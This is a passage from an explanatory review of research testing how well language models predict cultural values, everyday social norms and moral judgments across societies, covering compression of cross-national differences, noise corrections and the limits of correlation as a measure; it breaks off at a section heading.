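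Zhou and colleagues also reported that the less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights, such as agreeing that a husband should always know where his wife is. Three language models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, judged which answers were violations, and they came from the same families as the models under test. A manual check found their assessments 91% accurate, so the errors could be larger than the reported difference.

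A bigger limitation of both studies is that they asked models for their own answers. A model that gives American answers can still predict what Pakistanis would say, just as an American scholar of Pakistan can. To test whether a model gives American answers when it should be predicting foreign ones, researchers have to ask it how people in other countries would answer.

### Asking about a country, or in its language

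*LLMs and Cultural Values* did this with ten models from American, European and Chinese developers, using 63 questions from the World Values Survey and from a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Some prompts were in a country's main language and asked the model to answer as a human. Others were in English and asked it to answer as, for instance, an Iranian person. A further set combined the local language with the named nationality.

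Naming the nationality in the prompt helped more than switching languages. One of Hofstede's measures is individualism, how far people see themselves as independent of groups. When only the language changed, the models' ordering of countries on individualism correlated .36 on average with the human ordering. When an English prompt named the nationality, the correlation was .78. Changing the language and naming the nationality together gave .59. The .78 may partly reflect memorization, because Hofstede's country scores are freely available online and the models' training data may have included them.

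All the models were closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, wherever their developers were based. People in those four countries also answer much like one another, so this is better seen as resemblance to one group than to four separate countries.

The pull was strongest on some of the questions where people differ most. The table gives the coefficient of variation across the 11 countries, for people and for the models when an English prompt named the nationality. The last column divides the models' figure by people's, so a value below 1 suggests that the models make countries too alike (compression).

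| World Values Survey question | People | Models | Models ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of religion | 0.37 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| Justifiability of suicide | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Justifiability of homosexuality | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Justifiability of abortion | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| Justifiability of divorce | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Average of all the questions | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The models exaggerated some differences and flattened others, so the average alone makes their answers seem to vary about as much as people's do. The ratio is a rough measure, because the models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings, and dividing by a high mean makes the coefficient smaller.

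Models can also vary their answers by nationality without making them accurate. Asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama sometimes began its answers as a Russian with "Comrade".

In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) also asked about named countries, using moral questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. For most models, they scored each question by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to a sentence such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" and to the same sentence with "never" instead of "always". On the World Values Survey, these scores correlated with people's answers at .44 for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, but at −.33 for a Llama 2 model with 70 billion. GPT-4o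 did substantially better than the smaller and older models, but part of its advantage could come from an easier format. The researchers asked it directly for a number because its interface doesn't reveal those probabilities.

Each of these correlations also pools countries and topics. A model could score well just by matching the nearly universal view that bribery is worse than divorce, like the predictor in the earlier example that used only what all societies have in common.

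### A multilingual model's map of moral differences

Many users never name their country and just write in their own language. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether a model answering in Turkish, for example, draws on what Turkish writers think. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, how justifiable 13 actions are, ten times in each language that interviewers had used for the World Values Survey or its European counterpart. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews.

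The model's answers changed with the language, but the changes did not reproduce the differences between countries. Its answers matched people's best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues also measured how far apart each pair of countries was in the surveys and in the model's answers. WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

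Here too, the results depended on the topic. The model condemned cheating on taxes, taking bribes and similar offenses almost equally in every language, and more harshly than people did. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries, which contributed most to the similarity between the two groups. The paper is inconsistent about whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than people outside the West. More permissive seems more likely, since people in WEIRD countries accept these things more. The model's answers on political violence, which people in nearly all countries reject, varied more between countries than people's did.

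Part of this pattern comes from the study's design. The prompts named no country, so Mexico, Peru and Argentina all received the same Spanish answers, and Spain received nearly the same ones. Brazil and Portugal shared Portuguese. Sharing a language makes the answers for some Western and non-Western countries similar, even if the model can describe exactly how Mexicans and Spaniards differ. The results fairly represent what users get when they don't mention where they live, but they are weaker evidence about the model's knowledge of national differences.

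### How much a model's answers depend on the question

A model's answers to survey questions are often too unstable for these comparisons with a country's average. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites earlier studies in which models favored the first option listed, or answered differently when a question was paraphrased or when researchers forced them to use a fixed scale. Another study it cites found that larger models were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, but less so on controversial topics, where countries differ most.

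The ten models were steadier when the question stayed the same. Over 12 runs that varied only technical settings, an average of 87% of replies matched the most common one. GPT-4 was inconsistent when the prompt left its role open. Asked how important leisure is in its life, it sometimes replied "very important" and sometimes "not at all", explaining that an AI doesn't need leisure. The researchers dropped the prompts that gave the model no role from their main comparisons, but they note that most earlier studies had used such prompts. Even when told to answer as a human, GPT-4 gave usable answers to 91% of the prompts in English but only 36% of those in Persian.

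The human survey data have similar problems. In the World Values Survey, "having casual sex" was translated into German as sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and into Arabic as sex outside marriage. Any gap between German and Arabic-speaking respondents on that question could therefore come partly from the wording. Interviewers in Egypt didn't ask about casual sex or homosexuality, so there are no Egyptian answers on two of the items that divide countries most.

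Missing answers can also distort a country's average. Mohammadi and colleagues recoded refusals and unasked questions as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. If those zeros stayed in the averages, countries where people avoid a topic would look stricter than they are.

Random variation in models' answers can't easily explain their lean toward WEIRD countries, because noise should lower a model's resemblance to all countries about equally. A habit of giving fairly neutral answers, which *LLMs and Cultural Values* found on most topics, could explain some of it. People in many countries choose the strict end of the scale on questions about divorce or abortion, so a model that always picked the middle would look more Western than it is. But neutrality can't explain why the models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings. That looks like a real position, whether it came from the training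 text, later human ratings or the developers' own policies.

### Differences within a country

The measure of cultural distance also shows how much variation within countries a national average leaves out. The distance between the United States and Germany is 0.069, which means that about 7% of the variation in their answers is between the two countries and 93% is among people within them. Even for the countries most distant from the United States, at about 0.3, roughly 70% of the variation is within countries. Two randomly chosen Americans will often disagree more than the average American and the average German do.

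National differences still matter for tests that use averages. If 40 people answer in each country, averaging divides the variance from individual differences by 40, from 93% of the original total to about 2%, while the 7% between countries remains. But because people within a country differ so much, a match with the American average is weak evidence of how well a model predicts a particular American's answers.

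Country of residence is also a crude label for culture. About 16% of the participants in Many Labs 2 were born outside the country where they took part. In an exploratory analysis of the American samples, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that migrants and people born in the United States responded differently in 12 of 23 studies.

Models don't resemble all Americans equally either. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes a 2023 study in which Santurkar and colleagues put 1,489 questions from American opinion surveys to nine models. The models' answers were least like those of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Telling the models which group to answer for helped only modestly. Young online raters and a model might therefore share assumptions that older Americans would reject.

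## Everyday social norms, tested in the United States and then in 90 societies

A Swedish research group has twice asked models to predict how people judge everyday behavior, first in the United States and then in 90 societies, using almost the same prompt. Comparing the two studies shows how much a high score with American raters can leave out about a model's accuracy elsewhere.

### Why beating every American is easier than it sounds

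In the US test, GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and matched those averages more closely than any of the 555 participants did. Because people could answer only in whole numbers, Strimling and colleagues repeated the comparison with the models' estimates rounded, and GPT-4.5 still beat 553 participants. Among three newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

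A single person's opinions are a poor guide to an average, so beating nearly everyone at predicting it is less impressive than it sounds. The average ratings had a median standard error of 0.32 points, with about 40 ratings per scenario. This implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). If the scatter is normally distributed, a typical person misses the average by about 1.6 points per scenario (2 × √(2 ÷ π)).

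Each person rated 50 scenarios, so luck can't move anyone's average error far from that figure. The size of a single error has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the average of 50 errors has a standard deviation of only 0.17 (1.2 ÷ √50). Nearly everyone's average error should fall between 1.25 and 1.95. A predictor with an average error of one point would beat all but about one person in 4,000.

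Real people differ more than this calculation assumes. Claude Sonnet 4's rounded estimates were off by 0.95 points on average. By that calculation they should have beaten every participant, but about 22 participants did better. Some people's opinions are probably more typical than others'.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with a small group of people is more informative. By the same arithmetic, the average of six randomly chosen Americans would miss the survey averages by about 0.7 points, close to GPT-4.5's 0.68. Replacing a panel of six with one model query is useful, but less impressive than outperforming 555 people. GPT-4.5 also had room to improve, since a predictor that knew the true American averages would have missed by only about 0.26 points. That remaining error arises because 40 ratings give only an imperfect estimate of the true average.

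In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, Häggström takes nearly the opposite view and calls the game "rigged in favor of humans", because the right answers are whatever people typically say. This is true of people as a group, who can't be wrong by this standard, but not of any one participant, who has to match the average of 40 opinions with her own. Nguyen and colleagues treat language models as aggregators that absorb many people's opinions in training and reproduce something like the average. On that view, a model should beat individuals at this task for the same reason that a poll does.

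Strimling and colleagues concede that the models also had an advantage, because the researchers asked the models for the average opinion, while the participants gave their own.

Memorization is another possible explanation, but one of GPT-4.5's errors is evidence against it. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) reports a survey in which Americans rated the same number of behaviors, and that survey appears to be the source of the ratings. If the results were in the training data, a model could have learned them directly. But a model that had memorized them would be unlikely to rate waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, as GPT-4.5 did, when people gave it an average of 7.72.

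### Errors that the models share

When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to miss in the same direction. The correlations between the four models' errors ranged from .29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to .60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was .49, so by the formula for the effective number of raters, the four models are equivalent to only about 1.6 independent ones. A little of this overlap is an artifact of comparing all four models with the same imperfect survey averages, whose noise probably adds about .1 to each correlation.

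All four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies. People rated it 4.57 on average, while the models' estimates ranged from 6.11 to 7.53. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films often show romance in cinemas but seldom show anyone nearby being annoyed by it. The models underestimated the acceptability of mumbling at the movies, which people rated 4.00 and the models rated between 1.04 and 1.92. Mumbling usually sounds bad, but it may be the politest way to talk in a cinema.

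Other mistakes were specific to certain models. The three newer models were off by at most 1.13 points when rating waving to a friend in one's own room. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated reading in class about five points too low, while GPT-5's rating was almost exactly right.

Models can also share a mistake about how people enforce norms. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people recruited through Prolific how observers would react to 450 norm violations, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. When the observer was a stranger to the violator, people chose "do nothing" about 60% of the time. Six models from several developers predicted gossip, confrontation and other sanctions more often than people did. Models that learned from people's writing evidently don't always agree with people, perhaps because people write more about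 violations that someone reacted to.

### The same test in 90 societies

The US test can't show how much of the models' success came from knowing American norms rather than norms that people in many countries share. The 90-society survey, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, provides the ratings needed to find out. Between July 2023 and May 2024, researchers at 125 sites recruited 25,422 participants through email, social media and survey organizations, using 41 translated questionnaires. Participants rated 15 behaviors in 10 situations on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). In a typical society, the average for a scenario (one behavior in one situation) comes from 54 ratings.

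The survey by Eriksson and colleagues produced strong evidence that norms hold across cultures, because ratings varied far more across situations than across societies. The organizers write in a blog post, *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, that this surprised them because people usually discuss norms in terms of cultural differences. A behavior that seemed inappropriate in rural Bangladesh typically seemed inappropriate in urban Australia too. People also agreed on the reasons. When Eriksson and colleagues split the societies into more and less individualistic halves, the shares of people who called each scenario vulgar correlated at .96 between the halves.

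For the model test, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling reused the US prompt with a different society's name in it. After exploring GPT-5's answers, they publicly registered two predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They predicted that these models would portray societies as more alike than they are, and would rank societies more accurately on scenarios that people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models.

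The table shows how well each model ordered the 150 scenarios within a society, how well it ordered the societies on a single scenario, and its compression. A compression value below 1 again means the model made societies seem more alike than they are.

| Model | Within-society correlation | Cross-cultural correlation | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .86 | .27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | .83 | .24 | 0.43 |
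| Claude Opus 4.6 | .83 | .23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .87 | .33 | 0.47 |

As in the earlier variance example, a model can order scenarios well in every society by knowing only what the societies have in common, so the first column alone doesn't show that these models know everyday norms around the world. The other two columns show that the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size and were often wrong about which societies were stricter. A correlation of .33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation between societies.

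The models' estimates varied little from one society to another. On average, a model's ratings for a named society differed from its average ratings for all 90 by only 0.19 to 0.23 points. Its error within a society was several times larger, averaging between 0.68 and 0.93 points.

Across the scenarios in a single society, the models' estimates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as people's ratings, so the models weren't just giving middling numbers overall. They exaggerated differences between situations, such as a party and a funeral, and understated differences between societies, such as Sweden and Ethiopia.

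GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did some intermediate reasoning before answering, had the two highest cross-cultural correlations. Eriksson and colleagues caution that the settings weren't comparable, and four models are too few to show that reasoning helped. Still, the models may score higher with more time to reason.

### How much of the gap is noise

Some of the apparent difference between societies comes from chance in who took the survey. No model could predict that part, so it lowers the cross-cultural correlation and makes the survey's spread between societies look too large.

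To estimate the noise, Eriksson and colleagues split each society's participants into two halves and averaged each half separately. If the halves rank the societies in much the same order on a scenario, the differences between societies are mostly real. A standard formula converts the correlation between the halves into the reliability of the full sample's averages. The square root of that reliability is the highest correlation that could be expected from a perfect predictor. It was .90 on average, so about a fifth of the variation between societies was noise.

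The models' answers also varied from one request to the next, so the researchers compared the first two replies with the next two in the same way. They then divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the survey's reliability was about .81 and the model's was .76, so the corrected correlation is roughly .33 ÷ √(.81 × .76), or .42. Correcting each scenario separately and then averaging the results gives .40. The corrected correlations for the four models ranged from .26 to .40.

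To correct the compression ratio, the researchers counted variation between societies only if it appeared in both halves of the survey. Dividing by this smaller spread raised the ratio to between 0.47 and 0.54, so the models still captured only about half of the real spread.

The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the result either. The original prompt was missing a space before each scenario, and fixing it changed little. Asking directly how appropriate a behavior is in the named society, or using a scale from 0 to 100, also left the estimates too compressed.

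### Why kissing is easier than talking

The models predicted some differences between societies much better than others. GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation, averaged over the ten situations, was .62 for kissing, .58 for flirting, .42 for cursing, .28 for laughing out loud, .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking.

The best predictor of this pattern was how often people named vulgarity as the main objection to a behavior. Across the 15 behaviors, that share correlated .88 with the models' average accuracy. It still predicted accuracy after the researchers accounted for how much societies differed on each scenario, so those differences don't fully explain why the models did better on some behaviors. How often people called a behavior inconsiderate hardly predicted accuracy.

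Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity. A travel guide may warn tourists not to kiss in public, but it probably won't mention how locals feel about reading a newspaper on the bus. They call this interpretation provisional because it rests on only 15 behaviors.

Another possible explanation comes from the human survey, in which Eriksson and colleagues measured how much each society prioritizes protecting individuals over loyalty, authority and purity. Societies that do this more were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behavior, but stricter about inconsiderate behavior. For example, according to the organizers' blog post, societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies have looser norms about laughing in the park.

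A model that only ranked societies from conservative to liberal could therefore order them fairly well on kissing. It would do badly on talking at the movies, where more liberal societies may be stricter. This is a conjecture, but if it's right, even a correlation of .62 needn't come from detailed knowledge of each society's norms about kissing.

### Prompts in local languages

The main test used English prompts, while participants answered in their own languages. If a model's knowledge of Turkish norms comes mostly from Turkish text, an English prompt might not bring it out. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 30 scenarios for 16 societies, using the survey's translations.

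| Model | Cross-cultural correlation, English | Cross-cultural correlation, local language | Compression, English | Compression, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .24 | .33 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | .15 | .27 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .24 | .29 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .30 | .43 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Asking in local languages helped every model somewhat, but estimates that were more spread out weren't always more accurate. The spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates doubled, but its correlation rose by only .04. A language can shift a model's ratings for reasons unrelated to the society. For instance, the Turkish word for "inappropriate" might sound harsher than the English one, which would lower the model's ratings for any society it was asked about in Turkish.

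To check for this, the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When GPT-5.4 received all the questions in the same foreign language, the spread of its estimates was, on average, no larger than in English. The spread grew only when the questions about each country were in that country's language, as would happen if the languages were shifting the ratings. Two of the four models differentiated the countries slightly more accurately when each country's own language was used, but those gains were no larger than their standard errors.

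Algeria and Saudi Arabia offer a cleaner comparison, because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Any difference between a model's estimates for the two must come from the country's name. The researchers measured how much the models' estimated difference grew for each point of difference in the survey. Perfect estimates would score 1. The four models scored between −.02 and .10 in English and between −.19 and .06 in Arabic, so they recovered essentially none of the difference. The comparison covers only one pair of countries and at most 30 scenarios, and noise in the survey pulls such scores toward zero. But it suggests that a model can write fluent Arabic and still fail to estimate how social norms differ between Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

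### How the models compare with people in each society

Eriksson and colleagues also tested the models against individuals again. They compared each participant's ratings with the averages of the other participants in the same society, and each model's estimates with the averages for all participants in that society. The table shows the share of a society's participants that each model beat, with the most successful model first.

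| Model | Range across the 90 societies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% to 99% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% to 99% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 5% to 94% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% to 92% | 46% |

GPT-5 beat about 98% to 99% of participants in the US test but only 55% in the 90-society test. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the scenarios and rating scales differed. But the models' average errors were also larger as a share of the scale's range, at 14% to 19% across the 90 societies compared with 8% to 10% in the US test. The 90-society analysis doesn't identify the highest and lowest societies or give a separate figure for the United States.

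A low share doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows a society especially badly, because the share also depends on how much people there agree with one another. When they agree closely, each person's ratings are near the average, so a model has to be very accurate to beat them. Even a mediocre model can beat most people in a society where they disagree a lot.

The number of people a model beat was also a poor guide to how well it predicted differences between societies. Claude Opus 4.6 beat by far the most people but had the lowest cross-cultural correlation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation and beat many fewer people. Claude's advantage probably came from its less extreme estimates, which were only slightly stricter than people's ratings overall and exaggerated the differences between scenarios the least.

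### Can the samples explain the weak results?

The survey's participants weren't representative of their countries. On average, 70% of a society's participants were students. A model that correctly predicted what ordinary Brazilians think might have lost points because the survey had mostly asked Brazilian students.

In the 54 societies with enough students to test this, students' average ratings correlated .98 with everyone's. When GPT-5 was asked to predict students' ratings, its cross-cultural correlation was .30, compared with .28 for the general prompt. The mismatch between students and the general public therefore explains very little, at least for GPT-5.

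The samples also reproduced known differences between countries. Their average answers correlated with those from nationally representative surveys at .85 for belief in God and .74 for gender equality. This gives the samples some support, but it doesn't directly validate their ratings of everyday behavior, such as laughing in a job interview. Students from different countries may also be more alike than the general populations of those countries. If so, the real differences between societies are larger than the survey measured, and the models understate them even more than the results suggest.

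Careless answers could be a bigger problem. In the human survey, the share of participants who passed an attention check varied dramatically between societies. People who click at random add noise and pull all of a society's averages toward the same value, which makes laughing at a party and laughing at a funeral look more alike than they are.

### Home advantage or general flattening?

The models' weak cross-cultural results could reflect a home advantage, in which the models know American or Western norms in detail and other societies' norms poorly. The results could also reflect general flattening, in which the models know what most societies share but little about what distinguishes any of them, including Western ones.

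Eriksson and colleagues found that the models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, which could suggest a home advantage, but most of this relationship disappeared when they accounted for two properties of the survey data. In developed societies, the survey averages were more spread out across scenarios and the norms were closer to the global pattern. Before they accounted for these properties, the correlations between development and error were between −.52 and −.77, with each society's overall strictness removed from the comparison.

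Spread matters for a fairly mechanical reason. The models exaggerated the differences between scenarios everywhere, so they came closest to human ratings in societies where those ratings also varied widely between scenarios. A model could therefore match ratings from Denmark better than those from a poorer country even if it had equally little information about both. The adjustment isn't conclusive, though, because development and spread correlated at .71, which makes their effects hard to separate.

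A more direct test is whether the models' estimates reflected what made Western societies different. The researchers measured how far each society's ratings of each scenario were from the 90-society average, and how much of that difference the models' estimates reproduced. A score of 0.25 means that when people in a society rated a scenario one point above average, the model's estimate for that society was typically a quarter of a point above its own average. The table gives the range across the four models.

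| Region | Within-society correlation | Share of local departures recovered |
|---|---|---|
| West (38 societies) | .86–.91 | 0.18–0.29 |
| Latin America (14) | .86–.90 | 0.17–0.28 |
| Asia (22) | .81–.86 | 0.26–0.44 |
| Africa (16) | .76–.79 | 0.18–0.33 |

The West did best on the first measure but not on the second, where all four models recovered the most in Asia. Asia's lead may be partly an artifact, because survey noise lowers the score more in societies close to the average, as Western ones tend to be. But there is no sign that the models knew Western peculiarities better than those of other regions.

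This fits the earlier finding that the models' default answers were closer to their own estimates for the United States than to Americans' actual ratings. The models seem to default to American norms, but their estimates of those norms don't seem unusually accurate.

The models also understated differences over time. Twelve of the behaviors had appeared in a survey about 20 years earlier, so the researchers asked the models to estimate the older ratings too. Guessing that every scenario had become more acceptable would have given the right direction of change 56% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right 46% to 52% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%. This was a hard test, because the two surveys had different participants and most of the changes were small. But a model that captured American norms in depth should also capture something of how they have changed.

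The evidence favors general flattening, but the "West" in these results includes all of Europe, so it could hide an advantage for the United States alone. If flattening is the main problem, the models' success with American raters probably comes more from norms that people share almost everywhere than from specifically American ones. That success is then more likely to carry over to other countries, as the within-society correlations confirm. It also means that replacing the American raters with Turkish ones wouldn't have exposed the weakness, which the researchers could see only by comparing many societies on the same scenario.

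## Moral ratings and moral advice

Researchers have run both prediction tests and grading tests on moral questions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence and write that such evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. The best-known match dates from 2023.

### The correlation of .95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared moral ratings by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, with existing ratings by Americans. The ratings covered 464 short scenarios from five published psychology papers, such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car. After seeing 16 other scenarios as examples, GPT-3.5 rated each action from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated .95 with the average human ratings. Within one of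 the five sets, the correlation stayed above .93 across genders and age groups.

The paper called the finding "just one anecdote" and advised researchers to let data from models shift their beliefs only slightly. It also warned that models are probably most accurate about Western English speakers and can't model people whose cultures are missing from the training text, such as the Hadza of Tanzania.

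Dillion and colleagues suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend on features a model can detect, such as an intentional act, the damage it causes and a vulnerable victim. If so, much of the .95 correlation comes from judgments that people share nearly everywhere, and that part would hold with different raters. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions conflict. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model didn't, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

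### What a high correlation leaves out

Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier research had supplied some of the 464 scenarios, later led a test of the same GPT-3.5 model and of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations correlated highly with the averages from 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60. The models rated good and neutral actions higher than people did, and bad actions lower.

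Correlation, as noted earlier, ignores errors of level, such as every estimate being a point too high. It also ignores errors of spread, such as estimates that run from −4 to 4 while people's averages run from −3 to 3. Both appear in the average squared error, which has three parts:

average squared error = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × (model's standard deviation) × (people's standard deviation) × (1 − r)

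The correlation, r, affects only the last part.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues gave 30 of the 464 scenarios to new American raters and to several models, including GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the published ratings, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated .99 with people's averages, but they differed from those averages by 0.9 points on a typical scenario and were more extreme on 29 of the 30. The model's scores had a standard deviation of 3.8 across scenarios, compared with 2.9 for people's. This difference in spread accounts for 78% of the average squared error and the difference in mean rating for 2%, so the correlation reflects only the remaining 20%.

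A correlation of .99 is easy to reach on these 30 scenarios because none of them is borderline. People's average rating for each was either 2.4 or higher, or about −2 or lower. A predictor that rated every good action 1 and every bad action −1 would also correlate .99 with those averages, even though it would rate closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbor as just as bad as shaking a baby until it suffers brain damage. The full set of 464 scenarios may include more borderline cases, which would make the .95 correlation there harder to reach.

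Some of the models' exaggeration comes from comparing one answer with an average. The human average can reach 4 only if every person chooses 4, whereas a model needs to give that answer only once. Averaging can also increase the number of distinct scores, which matters for another finding from Grizzard's test. One person answering in whole numbers from −4 to 4 can use at most nine values. According to Ohio State University, the human averages took 57 different values across the 60 situations, while one model used only nine distinct scores and the other used 16.

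Even a small gap can be statistically significant when hundreds of people have rated each item. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split a sample of Americans into halves and compared the halves' average ratings of moral scenarios. The averages differed by 0.23 points, and the difference was statistically significant every time. GPT-4o-mini's typical error of 0.9 points is about four times as large, so it probably reflects a real disagreement with people about the level or spread of the ratings.

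### New meanings in familiar words

Schröder and colleagues suspected that models did well at rating the scenarios because the wording resembled their training text, so they rewrote each of the 30 scenarios to change its meaning while keeping most of the words. For example, "Cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "Cut the beard off of a local elder to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded version. The models got the same instructions as the people, including a warning that some of the behaviors might seem strange.

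| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, using about 10 million of their responses. The extra training made little difference here.

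In one scenario, someone campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated this 2.60 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.86. When "wrongfully" became "rightfully", people's average fell to −1.35, while the model's rating fell only to 3.81. People also disapproved of taking a shortcut to win a marathon and approved of running on the course to win it, but GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same, at −3.80 and −3.90.

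The raters in this test were still Americans, so researchers can test whether a model understands a scenario or repeats a familiar answer without recruiting raters from another society. The reworded scenarios have a different answer from the usual one for similar sentences, much as a foreign society's judgment may differ from the usual American one. GPT-4o-mini mostly gave the usual answer.

Dillion and colleagues objected in 2026 that some of the reworded scenarios made little sense. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes the elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. The researchers asked 727 people, a sample representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, how confusing the scenarios were. The reworded scenarios averaged 2.70 for confusion, and the originals averaged 1.45. People also disagreed more in their ratings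 of the confusing scenarios, which made the average rating a less stable target.

The researchers then wrote 72 variations of the scenarios, changing who was helped or harmed, how vulnerable that person was, or whether the act was intentional. The ratings of GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Qwen-3-32B correlated between .89 and .95 with people's average ratings of these variations, compared with .97 to .98 for the original versions. The models' average error was only 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

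This is good evidence that models can follow a change of meaning when the scenario makes sense, though the correlations have the same limitations as before. The attempt to explain away the earlier result is less convincing. On Schröder and colleagues' scenarios, the models' average error was 1.08 points larger for the new wording than for the old. Adjusting for people's confusion reduced this gap to 0.63 points, which was still statistically significant. Adjusting for their disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44 points, which was not significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.44 runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from no remaining gap to the whole original gap. Dillion and colleagues also concede that scenarios people disagree about may simply be harder for models.

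The campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners isn't nonsense, either. People's ratings of it varied a lot, perhaps because some skimmed the sentence and read "wrongfully". If so, careful readers would have rated the campaign lower than the average, and the model's error was larger than it appears from the averages.

### Asking for the range of opinion

Critics also often complain that models reproduce the average opinion but not the disagreement around it. Researchers often test this by asking a model the same question hundreds of times and treating each reply as if it came from a different person. The replies tend to be nearly identical, so the simulated population shows far less disagreement than the real one.

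Dillion and colleagues asked models directly how much people's answers varied. In one version, the model estimated what share of people would choose each point on the scale. In another, it estimated the mean and standard deviation of people's answers, which the researchers turned into a distribution. For the American moral scenarios, these methods generally came closer to the real spread of answers than asking the same question 500 times did. The best method depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when it estimated the shares, while GPT-3.5 did better with the mean and standard deviation.

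So part of the apparent narrowness came from how researchers asked the question. GPT-5 could also partly predict which scenarios divide people, since its estimates of the standard deviation correlated .53 with the real figures. But its stated confidence in its ratings was unrelated to the size of its errors.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 36 questions on family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which had put them to nationally representative samples in 32 countries. They tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Repeating the question wasn't the best method for either model in any country. The survey organization released these data after both models' training ended, so neither model could have memorized them, though both could have learned from earlier rounds of the survey.

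But a model can capture disagreement within countries more accurately without capturing how countries differ. For example, a model that gave all 32 countries the same broad distribution of answers could still beat one that repeated a single answer for each country. GPT-4.1's estimates of each country's average answers correlated only .60 with the real averages, and Llama 3.3's only .50. Like the earlier correlations from value surveys, these figures pool countries and questions.

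Neither model was consistently more accurate for Western countries than for others. GPT-4.1's average squared error was smallest for the United States, followed by Italy, Hungary, Sweden and Germany, and largest for Japan, Greece, France, Taiwan and Denmark. Llama 3.3 was most accurate for India and South Africa, followed by the United States. The United States' high rank for both models may reflect some home advantage, but the rest of the ranking depended heavily on the model.

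### The same moral questions in 48 countries

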